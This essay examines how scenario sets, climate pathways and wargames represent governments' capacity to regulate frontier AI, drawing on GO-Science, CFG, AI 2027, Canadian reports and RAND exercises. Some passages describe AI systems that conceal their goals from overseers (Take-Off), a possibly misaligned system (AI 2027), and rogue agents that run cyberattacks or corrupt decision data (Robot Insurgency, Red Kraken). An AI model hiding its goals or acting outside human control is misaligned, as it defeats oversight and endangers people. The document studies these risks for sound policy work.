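# Measuring governments' capacity to regulate AI in scenario work

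## What state regulatory capacity means in an AI scenario

State regulatory capacity over advanced AI is a government's ability to learn what frontier developers are doing, judge it, and put its decision into effect. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Political scientists have long argued about how to measure what a state can do. The question also comes up in scenario work, where a government office or a think tank writes several accounts of how AI might develop and asks what each would mean for policy. These accounts often describe governments only as "strong" or "weak".

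A few public bodies recur in the subject:

- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British science department, tests frontier models and has no power to regulate the companies that make them. Until 14 February 2025 its name was the AI Safety Institute.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American counterpart, inside the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and took the CAISI name in 2025, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* recounts. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.
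- The AI Office is the European Commission unit that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act.
- National competent authorities are the bodies that each EU member state designates to apply the AI Act on its own territory.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China is the country's central internet regulator, and its remit includes generative AI services offered to the public.

People use the word "capacity" loosely even when they have good evidence. Garance Burke wrote in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the US government's capacity to check AI systems independently had not kept pace with the technology. Burke also reported that CAISI gets $10 million a year (about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget), has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing research, and that there is still no standard process for testing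 how safely AI agents act in the real world. More money would help with some of these problems, but it would not by itself fill the director's post. The missing test process is a gap in the science, so it presumably affects Britain as much as the US. Anyone who describes US capacity as "weak" in a scenario for 2030 has to decide which of these facts the word refers to, and what would have to change for capacity to become "strong".

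### How people build a scenario set

A scenario set is a group of written futures, usually for the same date, that give different values to the same variables. A recent example, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), contains five accounts of 2030 for departments to test their policies against. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows after 2028 and job losses stay confined to certain roles and sectors. In "Take-Off", leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and have picked up concealed goals in training. A department can ask, for example, how its plan for retraining workers would fare in each scenario.

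Forecasters try to establish which future is likely. GO-Science does not assess how likely its scenarios are, and expects the real future to mix elements of several. Its manual for officials, *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), explains that forecasting models extend past trends using a fixed view of how the overall system works. High, medium and low cases vary only the assumptions within that view, but over a longer period the system itself may change. A scenario set is therefore not wrong just because 2030 turns out differently. Readers can still check whether its variables are clear enough for two people to assign the same value to the same country on the same date.

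Scenario builders start from critical uncertainties, factors that strongly affect the outcome and that nobody can predict with confidence. GO-Science uses six: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Each becomes an axis, a scale between two extreme but plausible outcomes. At 1 on the cooperation axis, rivalry over military AI drives conflict and disrupts supply chains; at 5, nations still compete but agree on shared governance standards. The Slow Burn scenario scores 3. The ends of an axis depend on where the world stands now, so even a 1 on capability means systems substantially better than those of 2026. Two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a scenario scores 2 or 3.

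Several axes together allow a great many possible worlds, and morphological analysis is a method for narrowing them down. As Ritchey (2022) describes in *General Morphological Analysis*, analysts first list the variables and give each a few possible values. Choosing one value for every variable gives a configuration, or candidate world. With $k$ variables, where the $i$-th has $n_i$ values, there are $n_1 \times n_2 \times \dots \times n_k$ configurations. Ritchey's example of seven variables with six values each gives $6^7 = 279{,}936$, too many to read through. The analysts therefore judge whether each pair of values from different variables could exist in the same world. Seven variables make 21 pairs of variables, each with 36 pairs of values, for a total of 756 judgments. The analysts then discard every configuration that contains a rejected pair, which Ritchey says typically removes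 90% or even 99% of all configurations.

A pair can fail because it is a contradiction in terms or highly implausible in practice. Ritchey also allows analysts to reject pairs on normative grounds if they do so carefully and label those grounds as normative.

GO-Science built the first edition of its scenarios, in 2023, from five axes with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

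CFG (the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank) put more work into the definitions. For its set *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, it narrowed 25 parameters to nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question with a written threshold. A developer is a "clear front-runner" if it is at least a year ahead of its competitors. A "multilateral AI safety agreement" exists if at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have set up a binding framework that restricts the development of models above some threshold. The nine questions allow 512 combinations, some of which the team excluded. For example, it excluded worlds with an escalating US–China race but no AI able to speed up AI research, because it thought governments would probably not treat AI as a top security priority without that ability. It also excluded worlds in which powerful models are free to download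 and no large-scale misuse follows. CFG says it did this because misuse matters more to policymakers, and does not claim that the combination is unlikely.

Written thresholds also let outsiders find mistakes. CFG's list of parameters defines a "narrow" American lead over China as less than a year, but its account of the combinations it discarded defines it as at least a year. An American front-runner a year ahead of everyone therefore rules out a "narrow" lead under the first definition and guarantees one under the second. This mistake would probably have gone unnoticed if the variable had been "strong American position". Ritchey calls exposing such mistakes "garbage detection" and counts it among the method's benefits.

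### Capacity, policy, will and aims

Policy is what a government has decided to do. Britain tests frontier models by voluntary agreement with developers. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the country's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended that arrangement in August 2026 but declined to rule out a law. If Parliament made testing compulsory, AISI would have the same staff and tools, but it would gain the right to demand models. Passing a law is a policy decision, but the powers it creates are part of the state's capacity from the day they take effect, whether or not anyone uses them. Capacity on a given date therefore includes the powers in force but not those only proposed.

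Willingness is harder to separate from capacity, because unused capacity leaves few traces. In 2026, President Trump rejected technology executives' calls for a coordinated global approach to regulation. Yet earlier that year, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated news report, his government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, and in September it reportedly told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models until US authorities had judged them secure. Mistaking Trump's reluctance for inability would have meant badly underestimating what Washington could do. Willingness can also exist without capacity. In a June 2026 House of Lords exchange, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer asked the government to give AISI the statutory power it lacked to delay or prevent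 the launch of dangerous models.

A government's capacity to regulate is separate from whether its aims are good. A regulator that successfully makes companies censor political speech has capacity, and a scenario author who dislikes the Cyberspace Administration of China's purposes still has to record whether companies obey it. The same distinction applies to CAISI, whose staff were recently asked to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press. Some critics fear that officials will now alter or mute the center's findings in deference to industry, which is mainly a worry about how the government will use its ability to test. Others think the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more funding, which concerns how much of that ability the government will have.

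### Turning a label into a variable

A scenario might include the sentence "the government can test frontier models". Nobody can observe an ability directly, so the scenario's author needs an indicator, something observable that stands in for it. The testing body's budget would be an input indicator, which measures what the government puts in. The number of models tested before release would be an output indicator, which measures what the government does. The output indicator looks closer to the sentence's meaning, and it seems easy to fill in for Britain because the testing body, AISI, publishes numbers.

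AISI's published counts of evaluated models don't separate tests before release from tests after it. *Our First Year*, its anniversary post of November 2024 (Ilott and Leung), gives a total of 16 models and mentions regular tests of models that were already public. In October 2025 Narayan told Parliament that AISI evaluates models both before and after deployment and had tested over 30 since November 2023 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). *Our 2025 year in review*, which Beaumont (2025) wrote as AISI's director, also gave a figure of more than 30 in December. The minister's answer of 28 April 2026, also on Parallel Parliament, was still "over 30". Because that figure is only a minimum, AISI could have run no new tests or a dozen in the six months between the two parliamentary answers.

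In January 2026 a parliamentary question noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Narayan's reply that the government gives no "running commentary" on such things, because of commercial and security sensitivities. Outsiders therefore know only about the cases that someone has named in public. In the June exchange on Westminster Brief, for example, the minister confirmed that AISI had tested two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before launch.

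To use cases like these consistently, the author needs a coding rule, the written test that decides which value a variable gets for a given country and date. A simple one might read:

> The value is "yes" if, in the twelve months up to the date, a named public body tested at least two frontier models before their developers released them, and a dated public statement by that body, its government or the developer names the models. The value is "no" if there is evidence that this did not happen, and "unknown" otherwise.

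On 30 June 2026 the United Kingdom gets a "yes" because Mythos and Fable are enough to meet the threshold of two. The January question is not sufficient evidence to count Gemini 3, because the person asking is not a permitted source. A statement from Google DeepMind would settle it. The threshold is arbitrary, so anyone who prefers five can state that and readers can see how the result changes.

Three months later, on 25 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had now declined twice within a month. Britain is still a "yes" under the twelve-month rule, since Mythos and Fable remain inside the twelve months. A rule based only on the newest model from each leading developer would have registered the change, giving a mixed result for September, because AISI had tested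 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, but had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. That result would have needed reviewing on 12 October, when Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The twelve-month rule probably suits a scenario set for 2030, which needs a value that does not change with each product launch, but the newest-model rule is better for judging how secure Britain's access is.

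Testing totals are hard to compare across countries because the institutes count different things. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* put CAISI's total at more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased. AISI counts models, while CAISI counts evaluations, and one model can go through several, so comparing 40 with 30 doesn't show which country tests more.

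Even an accurate count of tests would cover only part of the definition of capacity. Ilott and Leung write that AISI's tests are not "government safety certificates", and the institute never endorses a model as safe. A completed test is good evidence that a government learned something, but whether a developer then delayed or changed a release is a separate output with its own indicator.

### Five candidate components

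Most claims about what makes a government capable of regulating AI concern one or more of five factors. Resources are the staff, money and computing power a government can use. Legal powers are what the law lets it demand, forbid or punish. Access is the ability to examine a model directly, especially before release. Information is what the government learns about training and incidents, mostly from developers' own reports. Leverage is pressure it can apply without an AI statute, such as through purchasing contracts, export controls or a private request that a company would be unwise to refuse. A government uses access and information mainly to learn what developers are doing, resources mainly to judge it, and legal powers and leverage mainly to put its decisions into effect.

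People disagree about which of these matters most. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, The Next Web reported one commentator's view that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, which is easy to defend if capacity means resources. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute dependent on models that companies volunteer "has no teeth", and wanted independent testing made mandatory. For him legal power comes first. (Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed British regulation of online speech, which is a complaint about aims.)

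Someone who believes in leverage would point out that the government with the poorer testing body was reportedly the one telling the companies what to withhold. Britain got its access back in October after Narayan lobbied for it, but the arrangement still depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Asked whether it would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

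## Scenario sets that leave government capacity out

GO-Science wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* mainly for British officials and deliberately left their government's future decisions out of all five scenarios. There is a good case for excluding them, but the scenarios don't treat any other government's abilities as a variable either. The report's six critical uncertainties break down into 28 narrower questions, on topics such as training data, public sentiment and the cost of using AI. None of them concerns a government's ability to find out what a developer is doing or to stop it. The closest topic is international cooperation.

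### Why the reader's own government is missing

Suppose officials want to know whether compulsory testing of frontier models would reduce cyberattacks by 2030. They need a scenario for 2030 without compulsory testing, so that they can add the policy and see what changes. If that scenario already assumes how well the regulator performs, the assumption determines the answer in advance. The policy will seem to add little if a capable regulator already catches dangerous models, and it will seem bound to fail if the regulator does not work.

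The first edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), called this approach "policy off". The team also chose it because most of the experts they consulted thought governments would have to act to contain the risks and secure the benefits, so a future without intervention ought to be a hard one. They therefore deliberately included no largely benign scenario.

Another, more general argument for leaving government capacity out is that an axis is most useful for an uncertainty the reader cannot settle, such as how fast AI will improve. AISI's budget for 2030 is also uncertain, but British ministers will set it, and a minister who reads that AISI will be weak by then can decide to strengthen it.

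Officials can still consider failure when they use the scenarios. GO-Science suggests that they test a policy in each future, work backwards from a future they prefer, or add a shock. One kind of shock is the failure of a policy that everyone expected to work. GO-Science's example is a system of checks agreed between government and the leading labs, which breaks down because nobody can evaluate a general system across all its applications. That would be a failure of capacity, since the government could no longer judge the systems it was checking. On this view, the scenarios describe the world and their users fill in the government's part, much as players do in a tabletop exercise.

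The method allows for a government axis. For the 2023 set, the team combined expert workshops with a morphological analysis of five important and uncertain factors: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. They worked quickly because the results had to inform the AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

For 2026 the team kept most of this framework but rewrote the evidence and the stories. After peer review, it also split labour displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI is distinct from what AI does to their jobs. The same reasoning could justify separating what governments can do from whether they cooperate.

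### What GO-Science assumes about governments anyway

GO-Science scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on the six axes. The last column below shows the narratives' additional assumptions about governments, which GO-Science does not score.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation | Unscored assumption about governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
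| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Governments increasingly use trade controls to limit access to AI inputs |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Western regulation has little effect on leading Chinese systems |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | Washington steers the leading companies without owning them; allies struggle to confirm compliance with shared standards |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Washington steers the companies as in Augmented Growth; Britain has limited leverage in negotiations |
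| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | A US public-private partnership controls access to the best systems; China has nationalised its AI sector |

The scenarios depend heavily on the assumptions in that column. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, the US government uses "a range of policy levers" to control the direction and applications of the leading companies. GO-Science doesn't name the levers, which might be contracts, export controls or new legal powers. A British policy that depended on American help could have quite different results under each.

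A scenario set that excludes British policy can still be specific about the US government's capacity to regulate AI, because for Britain that capacity is an external uncertainty, like the speed of AI progress. It can also affect Britain quickly. The US government's reported instruction to withhold models and AISI's loss of early access both came in September 2026.

The GO-Science scenarios also specify some of Britain's capacity. In Take-Off, the US government gives its Five Eyes intelligence partners, including Britain, limited access to the leading systems several months after its own officials get them and several months before the public does, which amounts to pre-deployment access. In Transformation Economy, access to the most advanced systems sometimes depends on a country's geopolitical alignment. Slow Burn includes no comparable detail about access, and none of the five narratives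 describes what has become of AISI. Two departments could assess the same plan for compulsory testing against Slow Burn and reach opposite conclusions because one assumed a well-staffed AISI with early access and the other did not.

The first edition concedes that it is "implausible" to imagine the UK government doing nothing before 2030. The assumption can still be defended, since a baseline only has to be useful for comparison. But "no new policy" does not specify what regulatory capacity Britain starts with. Under "policy off", AISI could keep its 2026 budget and its voluntary agreements, or the agreements could lapse. One sentence fixing the budget and the status of the agreements across all five scenarios would remove the ambiguity without adding any combinations.

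Ministers also can't choose their government's capacity as freely as the argument about control suggests. They can announce a law this year, but recruiting people who can evaluate frontier models takes longer, and access to those models may depend on a foreign company or government. Much of the capacity available for a policy that starts in 2028 will depend on earlier decisions.

Britain's health department found that it needed to add governance to the scenarios. According to a GO-Science case study, the department adapted three of them, treated high AI capability as given, and reinterpreted the other uncertainties for health and social care. One of these, security, originally described whether AI systems behave as intended and how much harm people do with them. The department redefined it as whether governance frameworks can manage risk without holding back competitiveness.

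A Security score can't stand in for a measure of government capacity, as GO-Science's Take-Off scenario shows. Take-Off scores 1 on Security for at least two reasons: the leading system hides its goals too well for anyone to verify its reasoning, and people dismiss safety concerns because they are in an arms race. The first is a limit on what overseers can learn, while the second is a lack of will, which better testing equipment would not fix. GO-Science concludes that outcomes across its scenarios depend on "governance, incentives and institutional capacity", but readers can't separate the three using its scores.

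### Thresholds for the technology, but not for governing

CFG was much stricter about definitions, so its set is a better test of whether careful scenario-building brings capacity in by itself. Its nine core parameters are:

- economically useful AI agents
- AI able to speed up AI research at least threefold
- adequate guardrails against misuse
- a method for aligning systems that humans can no longer supervise
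- a narrow American lead over China
- a clear front-runner
- powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download
- an escalating US–China rivalry
- a binding agreement among at least 20 countries or regions

Only the agreement concerns governing AI. The rivalry parameter also involves governments, but it records only whether the US and China have launched huge projects to beat each other.

CFG chose nine parameters that mattered for large decisions and were as causally independent of each other as possible. The independence criterion is a reasonable basis for leaving capacity out. For example, CFG dropped the 2024 US presidential election because it expected the result to matter mainly through its effects on other things, such as export controls and the US–China race. One could similarly argue that a government's ability to inspect developers matters mostly because it makes an agreement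 more likely.

That argument fails once the agreement exists. The Centre for Future Generations' (CFG) threshold is met when the parties establish a binding framework, whether or not anyone can enforce it. CFG's essay on the lessons of the scenarios, *The closing window for AI governance*, explains that enforcement is hard because satellite images can locate a large data centre but can't show whether the developer inside is training a harmless language model or something with military uses. A treaty would meet the threshold with or without inspectors who could tell the difference, even though the two cases would soon lead to very different worlds.

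The same essay recommends that governments build technical expertise throughout their institutions, make their policy processes quicker to adapt, and improve their foresight. These recommendations are mostly about capacity. The researchers make them because AI moves quickly in all their scenarios while governments legislate slowly, and they may well be right. But technical expertise is not one of the parameters, so the set offers no controlled comparison of governments with and without it.

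Government capacity still affects the plots. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which contains the scenarios, gives each of five main stories two endings. In both endings of "Big AI", a few American companies dominate and the US restricts open-weight models. In one, "The agent economy", a European developer builds a model that can compete with the leading American ones. One large American company carries out its threat to leave the EU, and the other four stay. In the other, "Silicon blackmail", Europe has no good alternative. The European Commission steps up enforcement with surprise audits and steeper penalties, and two American companies suspend their European operations. The remaining three later begin pausing theirs too, as Brussels refuses to weaken its rules.

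The Commission in "Silicon blackmail" has enough legal powers but lacks leverage, because Europe depends on the companies more than they depend on it. CFG has in effect described two values of an important capacity variable without naming the variable or setting a threshold for it.

Other scenarios in the set assume that government capacity can appear very quickly. In "Diplomacy", verification depends on technical leadership from bodies such as AISI and on governments rapidly repurposing their computing resources. In "Decentralised mayhem", a research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful open-weight model by December 2027, and criminals use the uncensored versions that follow to hack on a much larger scale. By the middle of 2028, the US, the EU and China have passed harmonised laws against publishing such models, and the EU has turned its cybersecurity agency into a supranational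 police force. By contrast, the EU AI Act took over three years to pass, a delay the essay criticises. A crisis might well make legislators faster, but that is a substantial assumption about governments, and readers should be able to see and change it.

### What another variable would cost

The best practical objection to adding capacity is that scenario sets are already hard to manage. One more yes-or-no parameter would double CFG's 512 combinations to 1,024. Five such parameters, one each for resources, legal powers, access, information and leverage, would give $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ combinations even for a single government.

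Doubling the combinations doesn't double the work, though, because CFG discarded them by examining small groups of parameters. Nine yes-or-no parameters make 36 pairs, each with four possible pairs of values, so a full check of the pairs takes 144 judgments. A tenth parameter adds nine pairs and therefore 36 judgments, an increase of a quarter. (Checking every triplet as well would be more expensive, rising from 672 judgments to 960.)

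The tighter limit is how much people will read. CFG wanted no more than about ten scenarios and ended up with ten endings. If it had shown each future once with capable governments and once with incapable ones, it would have had room for only five different futures and lost contrasts such as the one between a licensing regime that holds and a pause that collapses. Writers who care mainly about the technology could reasonably choose not to vary government capacity.

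A scenario set could treat a government's capacity as a constant where it matters little and as a variable only in the futures that depend on it. "Big AI" already comes close to this. It would only need to add a definition of leverage, for instance that the EU has enough leverage if at least one developer based there offers a model that businesses accept as a substitute for the American ones. That threshold is debatable, but stating it would let readers see and challenge the assumption.

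### Capacity in the background of other scenarios

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a single timeline almost month by month and so has no grid of variables. It centres on a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. The US government in the story is slow to buy AI for its own use, but some of its officials know about OpenBrain's most advanced systems before the public does. After a leak reveals that the newest system may be misaligned, the government joins a committee that oversees the company.

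The story then splits into two endings, depending on whether the committee slows down. Until that point the government has the same information and formal powers in both, so the split depends on its judgment and will. In the slowdown ending, the president later uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him authority over private industry, to move computing power from rival companies to OpenBrain. A reader who doubts that Washington could do this has to rewrite the plot, because the scenario has no setting for government capacity that can be changed.

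In March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a more conventional exercise in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives took part. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026), uses three variables: which of five paths AI progress follows, from a stall to superintelligence; whether humans can control the systems; and whether the frontier has many developers, two main rivals or a single leader. From the 30 possible combinations, Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose five, favouring extreme futures that they thought governments had neglected.

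Unlike GO-Science and CFG, they name "public administration capacity", giving the example of officials' ability to understand the latest AI developments. It appears in a long list of variables that they mostly left out or "implicitly assumed". This is more candid than not mentioning capacity at all, but it leaves the hardest part to readers, who may try different values for themselves but are given none to choose from.

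Government capacity matters a great deal in Cass-Beggs and da Mota's second scenario, "Precarious Precipice", where AI is very capable but has not reached human level across the board. Technical bottlenecks are holding it there, and a breakthrough could end the pause at any time. In a footnote, they describe a variant in which governments impose the limit themselves and apply it everywhere. They think this would be hard to maintain but much less precarious. The technology is at the same level in both versions, which differ in whether governments decide to stop it and are able to. The policies they recommend for the original version, which include monitoring and controlling AI research, also assume that governments can do these things.

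A vaguer scenario can leave it unclear whether government capacity is assumed to be high or low. In "Algorithms in the shadows", one of four futures in Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026), people have limited legal protection and little ability to track the problems that AI causes. They feel powerless to get mistakes corrected and turn to community activism. Yet the scenario includes an invented letter from 2035 in which an insurer tells a customer about a class-action settlement offering refunds and data deletion, because its AI pricing broke privacy rules. Regulators may be weak in this world while courts work slowly but well, or the letter may be an inconsistency, so anyone scoring the government as "strong" or "weak" would have to guess.

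### How climate researchers projected governance

The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways used in climate research are five accounts of how population, education and the economy might develop over this century. They leave out new climate policy so that researchers can add policies afterwards and compare the results, which is much the same reason GO-Science leaves out British AI policy. CFG cites the pathways as a reminder to place AI futures within broader patterns of "governance capacity", but it did not give that capacity its own parameter.

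Andrijevic and colleagues, in *Governance in socioeconomic pathways and its role for future adaptive capacity* (2020), produced numerical projections of governance to match the pathways. They started from the World Bank's governance indicators, which rate countries on matters such as government effectiveness, the rule of law and control of corruption. They estimated how these ratings had varied with income, education and gender equality in schooling, then used the pathways' projections for those factors to calculate each country's future ratings.

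In the pathway with strong regional rivalry and slow development, about 30% of the world's population would still live under weak governance in 2050, while in the most sustainable pathway weak governance would have almost disappeared. The researchers then used the projections to estimate how well countries could adapt to climate change. A poor country's government might adopt the same adaptation plan in either future but have very different chances of carrying it out.

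The climate researchers left policy out of their scenarios but still stated how able each government would be to implement it. This is a strong argument against the claim that scenarios without policy must also leave out capacity.

Their principle is easier to copy than their method, which derives governance from income and education. That may be reasonable for general administration across the world over several decades, but it would probably work badly for AI. The United States is richer per head than Britain, yet its testing body has a far smaller budget. Scenario authors would have to estimate governments' capacity to regulate frontier developers more directly, but the oldest government testing bodies date only from 2023.

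## Government capacity in wargames and tabletop exercises

Because there are only about three years of real cases to study, some researchers invent an AI crisis and ask people to play the government. They usually run a tabletop exercise, in which participants take the roles of decision-makers and work through the crisis with a facilitator. The term "wargame" also covers much larger events that can last for days.

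The argument for measuring capacity in wargames and tabletop exercises is that some parts of it only show up when somebody tries to use them. A government may have a testing body, a cyber agency and emergency powers on paper, even though nobody has settled which minister can order a data centre offline. A player who needs that order will discover the gap within minutes. Someone writing a scenario can skip the question by writing that the government "shut the system down".

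Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, write that games suit problems whose important factors are still unknown, because players' decisions and arguments help reveal them. They work at RAND, an American research organisation, and study responses to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term that often means AI able to do every intellectual task at least as well as a human. They expect the US government to make most of its AGI policy in response to particular crises. If they are right, a list of the laws in force will be a poor guide to what the government can do in a crisis.

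### Five ways to put capacity into the rules

Intelligence Rising is a game about a race to build very advanced AI. Two teams play governments, normally the US and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the game's rules, which use several methods to represent what a government can do.

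The simplest way to represent government capacity in a game is as a stock of resources. Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power, and the facilitator uses these numbers to decide whether an action succeeds. Teams also have a score for AI research, which combines researchers, data and computing power. Scores like these are easy to use in play, but they treat different kinds of capacity as interchangeable. A government with plenty of chips and nobody who can evaluate a model could have the same research score as one with many skilled evaluators and few chips.

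Each team can also take only two policy actions per turn, which makes attention scarce. Each turn represents about two years, since a US election comes every two turns and elections are four years apart. In two years, a real government's departments can write a testing standard, negotiate with an ally and fund a laboratory at the same time. Two actions may be a fair limit for a cabinet in the first week of a crisis.

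A designer can delay policies, for example by having a law take effect two turns after players pass it. The turn structure of Intelligence Rising creates some delay. Teams choose their actions without seeing one another's, and the facilitator resolves them all at once, so a government surprised by a company's move has to wait about two years of game time to respond. A designer who fixes such a delay assumes that governments keep to their normal pace in an emergency, whereas CFG assumed the opposite in "Decentralised mayhem".

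A game's rules or an opponent can limit what players know. In Intelligence Rising, a team can keep its research or a policy action secret, and the facilitator resolves it in private. In *Red Kraken*, an exercise run by the Washington think tank CSIS, an AI agent playing China attacked logistics software used to forecast demand and schedule cargo, corrupting the information behind the US side's decisions. When secrecy is a rule, the designer has to choose which facts a government would miss and when it would learn them, which are among the things a study of capacity is meant to find out.

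Players can attempt almost anything, so the facilitator has to rule on whether it works. If the American team tries to nationalise an AI company, the facilitator can require an extra check for opposition in Congress, or a contest of soft power representing the company's legal challenge. The Chinese team can nationalise a company more easily. These rulings reflect assumptions about how each state works, and the three facilitators differed somewhat in how they handled nationalisation.

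Some games offer players a menu of policies. Crisis Response Journal's *Can wargaming help* describes a RAND Europe game about AI in healthcare in which players chose strict, moderate or minimal regulation for tools such as automated transcription of doctors' appointments. A menu records what the government decides, but the designer needs another rule to determine how many hospitals comply with strict regulation.

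### How state players behaved in Intelligence Rising

The facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. They found that state players were usually slow and reacted to harms that companies' products had already caused. Some government players were still working on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons even when companies were trying to automate large parts of the workforce. Many struggled to invent effective regulations. Governments that took strong action on safety early in a game sometimes shifted their attention to other issues in later turns.

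States were also behind on information, and were typically still dealing with one generation of AI when companies produced the next. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese ones, yet players rarely prioritized auditing AI companies. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or to jointly develop the most advanced AI, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was harder if players had put more effort into verification, but usually at least one party with substantial research capacity still tried.

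The lag is partly a product of the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments invested in regulation or foresight. The games could show only whether players would make these investments, and most didn't make them soon enough. But players had two policy actions per two years and had to think up their policies from scratch. In 2023 the team added a "policy tree" based on newer research into governing frontier AI, but the article leaves out the games that used it. Comparing the two versions would help to show how much of the slowness came from the players' lack of ready-made options.

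The facilitators report that full nationalisation is acceptable in China but not in the West, but they also made the rulings that put extra obstacles in the American team's way. American players very rarely invoked the Defense Production Act, which the president uses in *AI 2027*. The facilitators think companies had become too rich and influential by then for the government to take such drastic action. That may be true, but the games aren't independent evidence for it, because the facilitators themselves judged how much influence protects a company.

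The three facilitators filled in a documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games, and reported many patterns in words such as "usually" and "often". All three had helped to design the game and co-wrote the article. They also exchanged lessons as they went along, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people working independently would be.

Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. The other groups came from AI companies, universities, think tanks and similar places. The breakdown has no category for government bodies, although it lists three groups as "other". A student who has never drafted a regulation may struggle in a game for reasons that would not affect a civil servant.

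Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. To reduce their effect on the conclusions, the team had each facilitator write a separate list of answers before the group discussed them, and a colleague who had not run the games led the discussion. They note that at least 39 games included some players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. They would also like other teams to build their own games and compare results. Their choice of pace has held up fairly well. To jolt players, they made AI progress in the games faster than they expected it to be in reality, then found that this pace matched real progress better than their own forecasts had.

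I would put most weight on the things players did when the rules gave them a free choice.

In almost all games, the facilitator offered the team deploying the most advanced AI the option to delay for safety reasons, and no team took it. Many of those players came from backgrounds where people worry about AI safety, so ignorance of the risks is unlikely to explain the result.

### What RAND's players said they lacked

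RAND's "Day After" AGI exercises are shorter and have no scores. Ten to 16 participants, who need no preparation, spend two hours playing the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they recommend a response. In a second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they advise again. Note-takers record the discussion, so RAND relies less on memory than the Intelligence Rising team does. Analysts then list the capabilities that players asked for or seemed to need.

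RAND had completed 52 runs across nine scenarios by the time it published its first results in October 2025, according to RAND's Rich Girven. He said later reports would cover Cyber Surprise, among other scenarios. The first report was Predd, Chessen and Smith's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (2025). Smith and colleagues' report on Robot Insurgency followed that month, and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026) came out in April.

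| Scenario | Runs | Invented crisis | What players wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year; a US company then claims to have reached it and asks for government support | Ways to check technical claims, and a framework for working with AI companies |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A huge cyberattack turns out to be the work of AI agents that nobody controls | Rapid attribution and AI analysis, targeted shutdowns, backup systems |
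| Viral Uplift | 10, with 119 participants | An accidentally released AI-generated virus causes a pandemic, and others race to acquire similar weapons | Above all, biological surveillance and early warning |

In Robot Insurgency, an attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts vehicles, robots, water and power. Players didn't know at first who was responsible, and their best responses conflicted: they wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan if China was behind the attack, but needed China's help to lock down networks if a rogue AI was. They also doubted that the government could shut down selected systems, since it would need a list of what to disconnect and the cooperation of the companies that made or ran the equipment.

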